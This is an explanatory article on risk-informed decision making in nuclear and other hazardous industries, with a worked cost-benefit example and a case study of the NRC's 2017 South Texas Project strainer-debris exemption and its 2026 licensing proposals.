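# Risk-informed decision making: balancing safety against cost and performance in nuclear, aerospace and industrial operations

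## What risk-informed decision making is and how it works

Risk-informed decision making is a way of choosing between options in industries where a failure can kill people. Analysts estimate how likely each kind of failure is and how bad its consequences would be. Engineers, managers and regulators then weigh those estimates alongside engineering rules, cost, schedule and performance. The practice developed around nuclear power, and organizations in spaceflight, civil aviation, chemical processing and railways now use versions of it. Organizations use it to decide, for example, whether a reactor may keep running while a crew repairs a backup pump, or how much a railway should spend on automatic braking.

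These choices are hard because safety competes with other goals for the same plant or vehicle. Engineers could make almost any operation a little safer by spending more, running slower or shutting down, so a demand for "as much safety as possible" is not enough to choose between options. In *Risk-informed decision-making processes*, Zio and Pedroni (2012) describe risk-informed decision making as a structured aid for complex decisions with several objectives and significant uncertainty. It is meant to make decision makers aware of each option's risks while they consider everything else about it.

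### Risk as the answer to three questions

The standard definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). In their account, a risk analysis answers three questions: What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? The analyst writes a table with one line for each scenario, giving its description (s), its probability (p) and a measure of the damage (x). The risk of an option is the whole table, written as the set of triplets {(s, p, x)}.

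Many engineers define risk more briefly, as probability multiplied by consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading because the product makes a one-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand people equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person, and few people regard those as the same. They preferred a curve showing, for every level of damage, the chance of that much damage or more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, was less critical of the product. In *Staff Requirements* (1999), a paper that fixed the agency's vocabulary, the commissioners adopted the three questions and treated the product as compatible with them. Added up over all scenarios, the product gives the expected loss, such as the average number of deaths per year over a very long run. This is a convenient summary, but it leaves out how likely losses of different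 sizes are.

Analysts can estimate some probabilities by counting. If a pump has failed to start 3 times in 1,000 tests, 0.003 is a reasonable estimate. When an accident has never happened, there is nothing to count, so Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a degree of confidence. Assigning an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident in it as in drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. The probability therefore depends on what the analyst knows. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, a man in Los Angeles would have called it perfectly safe to reach into his mailbox because he didn't know someone had put a rattlesnake in it. An analyst who is unsure how often something happens should also report that uncertainty, for instance as 90 percent confidence that an accident occurs less than once in 10,000 years.

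Critics of risk analysis have long objected that the list of scenarios is never complete, and that the danger lies in whatever the analysts failed to imagine. Kaplan and Garrick answered that every alternative has unimagined scenarios too, so incompleteness alone is no reason to prefer one option. They added that the analyst can include an "other" category in the list and estimate its probability from the fact that nothing of the kind has happened yet.

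Both answers are weak. A new and complicated design probably has more unexpected problems than a familiar one, so the gap is not equal across options. A clean record is also weak evidence about rare events. By the time of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), American commercial reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. If meltdowns happened once every 67 reactor-years on average, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in that time. The record was too short to distinguish a rate of one per 1,000 reactor-years from one per 100,000 with much confidence.

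### Rules, calculated figures and judgment

For decades, regulators controlled hazardous plants mainly by rules. Under this approach, which engineers call deterministic, the regulator lists the accidents a design must survive and prescribes cautious assumptions for the calculations. The rules rely on defense in depth and safety margins. Defense in depth means several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to disaster. In a reactor, metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the tubes, and a containment building encloses the vessel. A safety margin is the difference between the load designers expect a part to bear and the load at which it fails.

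Such rules account for likelihood only in the choice of which accidents to list. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) gives the example of a reactor vessel rupture, which American regulators left out because they considered it too improbable. They put no figure on "too improbable". Of the three questions, the rules cover what can go wrong and what would follow, but leave the likelihood implicit.

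Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) models the ways a system can fail and calculates how often each is likely to happen and what would follow. It can help managers focus on the failures that contribute most to risk, including some that traditional methods miss. *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) gives an example from the Space Shuttle's auxiliary power units. Engineers using a traditional method had identified 313 failure scenarios and placed 106 of them on a critical list. A later PRA attributed 99 percent of the calculated chance of losing the crew or vehicle to 20 scenarios, two of which were not on that list.

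In risk-based decision making, a regulator decides by calculated risk alone, either adopting the option with the lowest risk or approving anything below a set figure. The NRC declined to endorse this approach in 1999, judging that it relies more heavily on PRA results than their uncertainties allow, especially uncertainty about completeness. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, reached the same position. Its expert group on nuclear safety pointed out in *A Framework for an Integrated Risk Informed Decision Making Process* (2011) that existing analyses had failed to predict some of the serious events that had occurred.

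Apostolakis, a defender of PRA, lists what the models of his day handled badly or not at all: operators who make an accident worse by doing the wrong thing, software faults, a poor safety culture, and errors in design or manufacture. Most of these gaps make the calculated risk lower than the true risk. One omission makes it higher, because crews in real emergencies often improvise rescues that no model includes. The NRC replied to such concerns that PRA reveals uncertainty rule-writers had always faced, rather than creating it.

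Risk-informed decision making keeps engineering requirements and considers risk estimates alongside them, together with cost, performance and judgment. The weight given to the estimates depends on the issue. They can show that a requirement is very expensive and protects nobody, or reveal a gap in the requirements. When the NRC consulted on its 1995 policy, one commenter complained of a bias toward deregulation, while another feared an extra layer of regulation. The agency applies five principles to changes at operating plants, only one of which concerns the calculated change in risk. *Assessment of Technical Feasibility of Risk-Informed Approaches and Gaps* (Azarm and Khericha, 2020) compares the NRC's framework with practice in civil aviation, the chemical industry, NASA and the railways, and finds that all four favor risk-informed over risk-based decisions.

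The drawback is that the process is somewhat vague. Apostolakis acknowledged in 2003 that no formal method existed for combining risk estimates with traditional safety requirements, and that the process relied on the decision makers' judgment. Two competent groups could start from the same PRA and decide differently. To address this, the IAEA group recommends that decision makers record each factor and the weight they gave it, so that others can check how much the conclusion depends on those weights.

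### Origins

Engineers were drawing diagrams of failure paths by the early 1960s, but, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, they had so little data that they used the results only to compare variations of a design. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert dissatisfied with the arbitrary choice of accidents in the rules, proposed a limit line for reactors: the more radioactive iodine an accident would release, the rarer it had to be. Beattie (1975) later used Farmer's line to calculate the highest risk that a reactor site would impose on any one member of the public. In the United States, Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the Reactor Safety Study, a three-year, four-million-dollar project whose results the NRC published in 1975. His team put severe core damage at about one event in 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years. Specialists had assumed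 that such events were much rarer and always catastrophic, but the team's calculations contradicted both assumptions. The team declined to judge whether the risk was acceptable and left that to society. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, both major investigations recommended wider use of PRA, and in August 1995 the NRC adopted a general policy of using it more in all regulatory matters, as a complement to the rules and to defense in depth. The agency is still extending the approach, and in August 2026 it issued a revised version of *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2026), a trial guide for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant.

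### The procedure

NASA divides risk-informed decision making into six steps and the IAEA into five stages, but the content is much the same. A team starts by stating the issue and the objectives, including any legal requirement that every option must meet. The IAEA's *Considerations on Performing Integrated Risk Informed Decision Making* (2020) describes this as possibly the most important step, because teams that define the problem badly make unsound and needlessly expensive decisions.

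The team then lists the options. After an unexpected event at a nuclear plant, for example, the regulator could order an immediate shutdown, let the plant run with extra precautions, or let it run at reduced power until the next refueling. Analysts estimate the risk and cost of each option, its effect on output, and the radiation dose that workers would receive carrying it out. They compare the results with fixed limits and the other objectives.

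Deliberation follows, and it is the least mechanical step. A PRA yields numbers, while a review of training or maintenance may yield only a description, so the IAEA recommends a team with several disciplines, including people who know the plant. If an option fails an essential requirement, the team can modify the option and assess it again. For example, a maintenance task that exposes workers to too much radiation might become acceptable with remote tools. A more senior manager who took no part in the assessment often makes the final choice.

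Once the organization has acted, it monitors the outcome and makes changes if performance falls short. Monitoring matters more here than in ordinary management because the decision rested partly on an estimate, which operating experience may contradict. The full procedure takes time. The IAEA does not recommend it for decisions that operators must make immediately, or where a regulation already determines the decision.

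### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts build most PRAs from two kinds of diagram. An event tree runs forward in time from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, which is the first fault or disturbance in a chain that could end in an accident. At each safeguard the tree splits into two branches, one where the safeguard works and one where it fails. Each path through the tree is a scenario. To find how often a scenario happens, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each success or failure along the path.

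A fault tree works backward from one failure to its possible causes. An early teaching illustration, from 1963, used a household water heater. The tank can burst from overpressure if the heating fails to switch off and the relief valve fails to open. Because both must happen, the analyst joins them with an "and" and multiplies their probabilities. The heating may fail to switch off because the thermostat sticks or because someone has wired it wrongly. Either is enough, so the analyst joins them with an "or" and, when the probabilities are small, adds them. The analyst continues down to parts with known failure records, then calculates the probability that the whole safeguard fails and enters it in the event tree. For a reactor, the two kinds of diagram together produce thousands of scenarios. Nuclear analysts add up the frequencies of those that end in damaged fuel to get the core damage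 frequency, the expected number of such events per reactor per year.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two safeguards is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single cause that disables several safeguards the designers assumed to be independent. A flood can disable two pumps in the same basement, and a mechanic who misreads an instruction can make the same mistake on both. The traditional rules require a plant to survive any single failure, and two identical pumps side by side may meet that requirement. The NRC cited the treatment of multiple and common-cause failures as one way PRA goes beyond it. The probability of these failures is difficult to estimate, however, and the calculated risk can depend heavily on the estimate.

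### A worked example

Suppose that a chemical plant suffers a certain fault 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. Two safeguards stand between the fault and a fatal accident. The first fails one time in a hundred (0.01) and the second one time in twenty (0.05). If the two are independent, accidents occur at a rate of

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 per year,

which is 5 in 100,000 years. Each accident would kill 20 people, so the expected loss is 0.001 deaths per year, or 0.03 deaths over the plant's remaining 30 years.

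The owner can install a third safeguard that fails one time in ten and costs $300,000 over the 30 years. It would prevent nine accidents in ten, averting 0.027 expected deaths. The cost per death averted is therefore $300,000 divided by 0.027, or about $11 million. If the owner's policy is to spend up to $2.5 million to avert a death, the third safeguard is not worth buying.

Now suppose the two existing safeguards share a power supply, so that when the first fails, the second fails half the time instead of one time in twenty. The other figures stay the same.

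| | Independent safeguards | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the second fails when the first has failed | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Accidents per 100,000 years | 5 | 50 |
| Expected deaths over 30 years | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Deaths averted by the third safeguard | 0.027 | 0.27 |
| Cost per death averted | about $11 million | about $1.1 million |

The accident rate rises tenfold, so the cost per death averted falls to a tenth and the owner should buy the safeguard. On these figures, the purchase becomes worthwhile once the second safeguard fails in more than about 22 percent of the cases where the first has failed.

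Routine testing might never reveal which column is true. If technicians test the safeguards one at a time, they will find in both cases that the first fails one time in a hundred and the second one time in twenty. The shared power supply causes only a tenth of the second safeguard's failures, but those are the fatal ones. An analyst has to find the dependence by tracing cables and asking how the safeguards could fail together.

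The third safeguard may have the same problem. If it also drew on the shared supply and failed half the time in these accidents, it would avert only 0.15 deaths, at a cost of $2 million per death averted. That is still within the owner's policy, but much less cost-effective than in the table.

### Limits, costs and comparisons

Decision makers judge such results by three common kinds of criterion. The first is a fixed limit, a level of risk that an operation must not exceed. Space agencies set thresholds for the loss-of-crew probability, which is the estimated chance that a mission kills its crew. *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, by Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, shows how such thresholds relate to the formal theory of choice. The NRC has numerical objectives for core damage frequency, which it uses, with allowance for uncertainty, when it considers new requirements for plants in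 general. If the limit for the invented plant were one accident in 10,000 years, the plant would meet it with independent safeguards, but with the shared supply its accident frequency would be five times the limit.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the notion of an acceptable level of risk. They argued that no rational person accepts a risk except in return for something, so the only sensible question is which option offers the best mix of cost, benefit and risk. In their view, even a small risk is unacceptable if someone could remove it cheaply. Their argument works well for a person who both runs the risk and enjoys the benefit. It is less persuasive for the neighbors of a plant, who may carry much of the danger while the owner collects the profit. A fixed limit gives those neighbors some protection that does not depend on how the owner weighs costs and benefits.

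The worked example used a cost-benefit criterion. In 1995 the NRC compared the cost of a safety improvement at a nuclear plant with $1,000 for each person-rem it would avoid. A person-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed. British law tilts the comparison toward safety by requiring operators to reduce risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Every version of the test needs a price for avoided harm, and setting that price is a value judgment that no PRA can supply.

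Comparing options with one another avoids part of that difficulty and can reveal a better choice. Suppose the plant's owner could give the two existing safeguards separate power supplies for $150,000. That would cut the accident rate from 50 to 5 in 100,000 years, the same reduction the third safeguard achieves with the supply still shared, at half the cost. After that repair, the third safeguard would again cost $11 million per death averted. An owner who had asked only whether the third safeguard passed the cost test would have bought it and missed the better choice. Bad data also affect comparisons less, since an error in the frequency of the initiating event affects all the options alike. But comparing options does not protect the owner if all of them are poor.

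Risk-informed decision making openly considers output and schedule. The IAEA divides plant operators' risk-informed decisions into those aimed at safety and those aimed at economics. Economic decisions include doing maintenance while the reactor runs, refueling less often and raising the reactor's power, and they usually need the regulator's approval. Apostolakis observed that safety specialists first distrust PRA, then use it to find unsuspected failures, and only after years of experience use it to relax requirements that add cost but little safety. By his account, the American nuclear industry took about 25 years to reach that last stage.

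Lost production can cost more than the equipment. If the invented plant had to close for ten days to install the third safeguard, at $50,000 a day, the total cost would rise from $300,000 to $800,000. With the shared power supply, the cost per death averted would then be about $3 million, more than the owner is willing to pay.

The owner could instead wait 18 months for the next planned shutdown and lose no production. The delay would add about 0.0135 expected deaths and save $500,000, or about $37 million for each expected death, so waiting is easily the better choice by the cost test. But the plant would have to stop at once to meet the limit of one accident in 10,000 years.

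## South Texas nuclear plant: leaving insulation in place

The South Texas Project, a nuclear plant in Matagorda County, Texas, has two pressurized water reactors. Some of the piping around the reactors has fibrous insulation. Under the NRC's conservative methods of analysis, that insulation could stop the emergency cooling from working after certain pipe breaks. The plant's operator, STP Nuclear Operating Company, argued that those breaks are too rare to justify removing the insulation, and the NRC agreed in July 2017.

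### The strainer problem

If a large pipe breaks in such a reactor, cooling water pours into the containment building. Emergency pumps first replace it with water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, the pumps draw the water that has collected in a sump on the containment floor and send it back through the reactor. Strainers over the sump keep debris out of the pumps.

The escaping jet can tear insulation from nearby pipes, and the water then carries the fibers to the sump. Fiber that builds up on the strainers restricts the flow to the pumps. A pump that cannot draw enough water fills with vapor bubbles and may fail. Fine fibers that pass through the strainers can lodge in the fuel and obstruct the cooling water. Other pumps, which spray water inside the containment to cool it and clean its air, draw on the same sump, so clogged strainers would be a common-cause failure.

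Debris had already blocked strainers in several incidents at boiling water reactors, the other common American type. The NRC opened a study of pressurized water reactors in 1996, and in September 2004 it asked their operators to evaluate the problem and fix it where necessary. *Generic Safety Issue 191*, by Billings, Kaspar and Kee, describes what happened at South Texas. It is an insider's account, since Billings and Kaspar worked for the operator.

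The company first replaced its 56-square-foot strainers with 1,880-square-foot ones and tested the new ones with the largest load of debris it then thought possible. The engineers had assumed that the jet from a broken pipe would destroy fibrous insulation within seven pipe diameters of the break. After the tests, the accepted distance rose to 17 diameters. A sphere with the larger radius has about 14 times the volume, so the tests no longer covered the worst breaks.

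The operator could remove the remaining fibrous insulation, or it could try to show that the risk of leaving it in place was very small. Its staff estimated that removal would cost about $43 million and give workers a combined radiation dose of 176 rem, which is the American legal limit for about 35 workers over a year. In late 2010 the NRC's commissioners had told their staff to look into risk-informed ways of resolving the strainer issue, and in 2011 South Texas became the pilot plant.

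### Regulatory Guide 1.174

An American operator that wants to change the terms on which the NRC licensed its plant can support the request with a PRA. The NRC explains how in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. The guide is not law, and an operator may propose another method, but most follow it. The NRC judged South Texas by the 2011 edition, which had the same principles and numerical limits. The 2018 edition mainly expanded the advice on defense in depth.

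The NRC expects every change to satisfy five principles:

1. The plant still meets the regulations, unless the operator is explicitly asking for an exemption.
2. The change is consistent with defense in depth.
3. The plant keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The operator monitors the effects of the change.

For the principle on risk, the guide sets limits on core damage frequency and large early release frequency. The second covers accidents where radioactive material escapes from the containment before the authorities can evacuate or shelter the people nearby. The table gives the limits in events per million reactor-years, alongside the final South Texas estimates.

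| | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the NRC will consider without a calculation of the plant's total | below 1 | below 0.1 |
| Increase it will consider only if the plant's total is below the limit in the next row | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Limit on the plant's total | 100 | 10 |
| Increase it would not normally consider | above 10 | above 1 |
| Estimated increase at South Texas | 0.15 | 0.000375 |

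A change has to meet both sets of limits. If there are signs that the plant's total core damage frequency is well above 100 per million reactor-years, the NRC wants the operator to look for ways to reduce the risk, so even a very small increase can be a problem. The staff also consider the cumulative effect of successive changes, so an operator cannot easily split one large increase into many small ones.

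The NRC treats these limits as approximate. Its reviewers examine a request more closely as its figures approach a limit, and an operator slightly over one can argue that the model overstates the risk or omits a benefit. A change that falls below the limits must still satisfy the other four principles to be approved. Operators have used the same approach for many purposes, such as getting more time to repair safety equipment. The NRC misused it when it let the Davis-Besse reactor delay a shutdown.

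### Where the limits come from

The limits come from safety goals that the NRC's commissioners adopted on August 4, 1986. They decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbors' existing risk of dying soon after an accident, and no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying of cancer.

Suppose that a person living near a plant has a 1 in 500 chance of dying of cancer each year and a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an ordinary accident. The goals allow the plant to add a yearly risk of 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer and 1 in 2 million for early death. To compare a plant with those figures directly, analysts would have to model what happens to people after a release, which adds assumptions and uncertainties. The NRC therefore uses core damage frequency as a stand-in for the cancer risk and large early release frequency for the risk of early death.

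In this example, a plant with 100 core damage events per million reactor-years would meet the cancer goal if each event gave the neighbor less than a 2 percent chance of fatal cancer. With 10 large early releases per million reactor-years, it would meet the goal for early deaths if each release gave the neighbor less than a 5 percent chance of dying soon afterward. A "very small" increase in core damage frequency is at most one hundredth of the limit on total core damage frequency.

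Lyman (2022), in *Comments on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Part 53 Preliminary Proposed Rule Language*, objected that the goals' health measures are crude and archaic and ignore the groups whom radiation harms disproportionately. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The objection is reasonable, since a limit for the average neighbor may leave a child or a pregnant woman with a higher risk than the commissioners intended. The NRC has kept the goals as the basis of the guide.

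In one respect, the guide is stricter than it had to be. The NRC considered letting operators drop any measure that was not necessary for adequate protection, the level of safety that the law requires regardless of cost. It rejected the idea because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing, even in a mature industry. For example, South Texas had been running for years before the NRC opened its study of the strainers.

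### How the operator made its case

The operator's first estimate, completed by the end of 2011, was that leaving the insulation in place would add about 0.5 core damage events and 0.0003 large early releases per million reactor-years. Both increases were within the range the NRC calls very small. Approval took almost six more years and required the operator to answer just over 390 formal questions from the agency, by Billings and colleagues' count.

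Most of the delay came from the team's decision to simulate the whole accident. The team eventually included four universities, a national laboratory and seven other utilities. Its computer models estimated how much debris each break would produce, how much would reach the strainers and the fuel, and whether enough water would still get through. The team then entered the resulting probabilities in the plant's PRA.

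The NRC staff doubted some of the physics. The first estimate ignored chemical effects, in which substances in the water form solids that further clog the mat of fiber. The team ran 30-day tests and found that these effects were negligible under realistic conditions. But the staff also questioned the equations used to calculate flow resistance from the amount of debris, and in 2014 it became clear that settling this could take many years of testing.

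The team then adopted a simpler method, which it called Risk over Deterministic, or RoverD. The analysts considered breaks of every size and direction at about 628 locations, most of them welds. They calculated how much fine fiber each break would send to the sump, using the conservative assumptions that the NRC already accepted. They compared each amount with 191.78 pounds, which the plant's tests had shown its strainers could handle.

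At 575 locations, no break exceeded the benchmark. The analysts set these locations aside, because the plant met the ordinary rules there. At the other 53, they found the smallest break that exceeded the benchmark and assumed that every break of that size or larger would damage the core. The increase in risk was then the sum

f₁(d₁) + f₂(d₂) + f₃(d₃) + …,

where d is the diameter of the smallest failing break at a location and f(d) is the yearly frequency of a break at least that large there. If the smallest failing break at some weld was 14 inches across, for example, the analysts counted the full frequency of breaks of 14 inches or more at that weld as core damage.

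The operator made a similar assumption about the hot legs, the pipes that carry heated water out of the reactor. The conservative analysis could not show that the fuel would stay cool after a hot-leg break wider than 16 inches, so the operator counted all such breaks as failures, although some would not have blocked the cooling.

The final estimates were increases of 0.15 core damage events and 0.000375 large early releases per million reactor-years. The core damage figure is about one seventh of the limit for a very small increase, and the release figure is less than one two-hundredth of its limit. The operator was not proposing to alter the plant, so these increases are the difference in risk between the plant as it stands and a hypothetical one in which debris never does any harm.

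On July 11, 2017, the NRC approved the method and issued the exemptions the operator needed. The NRC's *STP Nuclear Operating Company; South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2* (2017) lists four requirements. One governs how operators calculate the performance of emergency cooling, and the others cover emergency cooling itself, removing heat from the containment, and cleaning the containment's air. The NRC had interpreted all four as requiring a conservative calculation for every break. The exemptions apply only to the breaks that failed the plant's test and to the large hot-leg breaks. For all other breaks, South Texas must still use the conservative calculation.

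### What defense in depth and safety margin added

The NRC must find "special circumstances" before it can grant an exemption. At South Texas, it reasoned that the risk was so small that the conservative calculation was not needed to protect the public, which is the purpose of the rules. An operator could make the same argument against almost any conservative rule at any plant with a low enough risk estimate. A decision that rested only on that estimate would be risk-based. Whether this one was risk-informed therefore depends largely on whether defense in depth and safety margins had a real influence on it.

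Safety margin clearly affected the decision. The calculated risk was within the limit in 2011, so a regulator that looked only at that figure could have approved the request that year. The NRC distinguishes three sources of uncertainty in a PRA: the numbers that go into the model, the structure of the model, and whatever the model leaves out. It considers averaging adequate for the numbers but acknowledges that no formal method exists for the other two. The dispute over resistance to flow concerned the structure of the model, and RoverD avoided it by assuming failure in any case the test results did not cover.

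As a result, the plant kept the traditional margin at more than 90% of the locations. The margin was also larger than it looked, because the strainer tests had included a calcium silicate insulation that is especially prone to blocking flow, which the company had since removed from the plant.

It is harder to see what defense in depth contributed. In its notice, the NRC states that the change is consistent with defense in depth and refers readers to a separate safety evaluation for the details. According to the conservative calculation, a single broken pipe at any of the 53 failing locations could lead to core damage even if every pump started as designed. Preventing core damage is one of the four layers of defense that the NRC lists. For these breaks, the operator was relying on the other three: a robust design that makes accidents unlikely, a containment that holds in the radioactive material,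 and measures such as evacuation.

The containment matters most of those, and debris could weaken it too because its sprays depend on the sump, although its fan coolers do not. The operator's estimates imply that only one core damage event in 400 would lead to a large early release, so the operator's case assumes that the containment would nearly always hold.

The NRC's staff use seven considerations to judge defense in depth, such as the balance between layers, protection against common-cause failures and the risk of human error. One is whether a system's backups are adequate for the expected frequency of the events it has to handle. The judgment is supposed to be a check on the risk calculation, but this consideration makes it depend partly on the same estimate of how often pipes break. If that estimate is badly wrong, both the calculated risk and part of the case for defense in depth are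 wrong. Defense in depth was therefore a weaker safeguard at South Texas than its place in the list of principles suggests.

The frequency of large breaks is also the figure with the least evidence behind it. No pressurized water reactor has had a break that large, so the operator took its frequencies from an NRC study that pooled expert judgments. Because the experts disagreed, the team repeated the calculation with every version of the frequencies in the study. The operator's monitoring can detect changes in the amount of insulation or the condition of the pipes, but it cannot confirm a rate of one event in nearly seven million reactor-years.

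The decision would still hold with a fairly large error in the estimate, however. The true frequency would have to be about seven times the estimate before the increase no longer counted as very small, and about 67 times before it reached a level that the NRC would not normally consider.

Comparing costs and benefits also supports leaving the insulation in place. If both reactors run for another 30 years, debris would cause an expected 0.000009 core damage events over those 60 reactor-years, so removing the insulation would cost about $4.8 trillion for each event prevented. At $500 billion per accident, removal would pay for itself only if the true risk were about ten times the estimate.

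The workers' dose can be compared with the public's risk in a similar way. By the usual rule of thumb, a combined dose of 2,000 rem causes about one fatal cancer, so 176 rem would cause about 0.09. Removing the insulation would save that many lives only if the accidents it prevented would each have killed about 10,000 people. On the operator's figures, the work would probably have done more harm than good.

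These comparisons also depend on the estimated frequency of large breaks. If large breaks were 100 times as common as the experts thought, removing the insulation would save as many lives as it took if each accident killed about 100 people. It would cost about $48 billion per accident prevented, which might well be worth paying. The cost and dose figures also come from the operator. Still, the cost would have to be a tenth of the operator's figure or less to change the conclusion, and the NRC's decision looks sound.

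### The rules in 2026

South Texas needed exemptions because the NRC's rules prescribed a method of analysis. Since then the agency has been changing the rules themselves to allow the use of risk information. It wrote its older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52 of its regulations, for large water-cooled reactors. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to produce a framework for reactors of any type, according to the law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). The NRC published the result, Part 53, on March 30, 2026.

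Part 53 is optional. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes it as less prescriptive than the older rules. Applicants assess their design with a PRA, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination. They can use comprehensive risk metrics, which measure the whole plant's risk in a form that suits its design. These metrics are useful because core damage frequency means little for some new designs, such as those whose fuel is liquid in normal operation.

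In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which instructs the NRC to rewrite its regulations and, where feasible, to set clear numerical thresholds that keep safety assessments focused on "credible, realistic risks". On July 16, 2026, the NRC published its main response for reactors, a proposal of more than 500 pages titled *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*.

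Many existing rules contain acceptance criteria, such as a temperature or pressure that the plant must not exceed in an accident. Under the proposal, an operator could suggest an alternative criterion and justify it with risk information, without seeking an exemption. Operators could also depart from the general design criteria if they justified the departure in the application. These criteria are broad requirements, and they include three of the four requirements at issue in South Texas.

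For a public meeting that August, the NRC (2026) prepared slides comparing the new route with an exemption. Applicants using the new route would not have to show special circumstances, but they could replace only acceptance criteria, whereas an exemption can cover any part of a regulation. They would also have to provide the same level of safety as the existing criterion, which is a higher standard than the exemption requirement that the change pose no undue risk.

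South Texas might not have found the new route easier. It could have dealt with the three design criteria in its application. But its other exemption was from the required method of calculation, and the operator still committed to meeting the acceptance criteria for emergency cooling, so the new provision might not have applied. The safety standard might also have been a problem, because the operator had admitted to a small increase in risk, and a strict reviewer could have denied that this was the same level of safety.

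Another part of the proposal would let operators approve more changes themselves. They can already make changes without asking the NRC if the changes cause no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident or equipment malfunction, and the proposal would let them show this with PRA results. The increase would have to be below 0.5 core damage events and 0.05 large early releases per million reactor-years, half the guide's limits for a very small increase. The South Texas estimates are below both figures, but an operator could not use this route to avoid complying with a regulation.

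The NRC scheduled the final rule for December 2026. As of December 5, the agency did not appear to have published it. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that the first major change to the agency's reactor rules under the executive order was a narrower one in October. It lets applicants reuse safety analyses and test data from Department of Energy and Department of War demonstration reactors.

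Supporters of the July proposal argue that the old criteria are outdated and that exemptions are a slow and uncertain way around them. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh promised to remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (*A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, Nuclear News, 2026). The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion, or about $800 million with future savings discounted at 7 percent a year. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes new reactors, sees many potential benefits but has urged the NRC to check that its new rules work together as a system.

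Eleven state attorneys general asked the NRC to withdraw the proposal in their *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026). They object first to the comment period, which lasted about 45 days and overlapped with those for three related proposals. The NRC refused every request for more time, although it had allowed 120 days for the draft of Part 53. The attorneys general also fear weaker independent oversight. Illinois, which has more nuclear generation than any other state, told the NRC that it supports modernization but wants the agency to keep doing its own inspections and verification.

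The most detailed technical review came from the NRC's expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). The committee supported the proposal in general and the alternative acceptance criteria in particular, partly because applicants would still have to maintain defense in depth and safety margins. It warned that such broad changes, made so quickly, could contradict one another, and that removing prescriptive requirements might create new weaknesses.

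To set the thresholds that the executive order had asked for, the NRC's draft guidance would classify by frequency the faults and breaks that start accidents. Operators would not have to analyze those expected less than once in a million reactor-years unless another regulation required it. By the operator's estimate, the combined frequency of all the breaks that failed the test at South Texas is below that threshold, and they would stay in the analysis only because a separate rule covers pipe breaks. The committee also suggested adding limits on consequences to each frequency class, since frequency is only part of risk.

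The committee was most concerned about letting operators approve their own changes. It found that the draft guidance explains in detail how good a PRA must be and which frequencies are acceptable, but gives operators little help in deciding whether a change preserves defense in depth and safety margins. Those decisions take considerable judgment, and NRC staff currently check them when reviewing requests under Regulatory Guide 1.174. The committee recommended that the staff focus on these decisions in the first audits of self-approved changes, and revise the guidance if the audits find problems.

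## Repairing safety equipment while a reactor runs

Safety equipment sometimes breaks while a reactor is running, and operators also take it out of service for maintenance. Either way, someone has to decide how long the plant may keep producing power without it. American plants used to follow fixed time limits. In 2007 South Texas became the first plant with broad permission to calculate the limit from its probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), based on which equipment is out of service at the time.

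### Fixed repair times

A reactor's license includes technical specifications, operating rules that list the equipment the plant needs and how long the plant may run without each item. The limit might be 4 hours, 72 hours or 7 days. If the crew has not finished the repair by then, operators typically have 6 hours to stop the reactor and 36 hours to cool it down.

An NRC official explained in *Meeting of the Subcommittee on Reliability and Risk Assessment* (2007), the transcript of an NRC advisory committee hearing, that the plants' designers chose these time limits cautiously and considered one system at a time. Fixed limits can therefore be too strict for a single minor fault and too lenient when several systems are out of service at once, each within its own limit.

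Shutdowns are expensive. A reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth about $1 million at $40 per megawatt-hour.

Shutdowns also carry risk. Mann (2021) argued this in *Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback* on behalf of the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group that drafts changes to the rules. Most of the equipment in the specifications is on standby, so losing it does not disturb a reactor that is running steadily. Going from full power to a cold shutdown, by contrast, uses a wide range of equipment and procedures, and operators make more mistakes when they are short of time. According to the NRC's enforcement guidance, a reactor is safest when it is either running at power or fully shut down, and moving between the two can increase risk. The fuel also keeps producing heat after the reactor stops, so the plant still needs cooling, possibly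 from the system that the crew is trying to repair.

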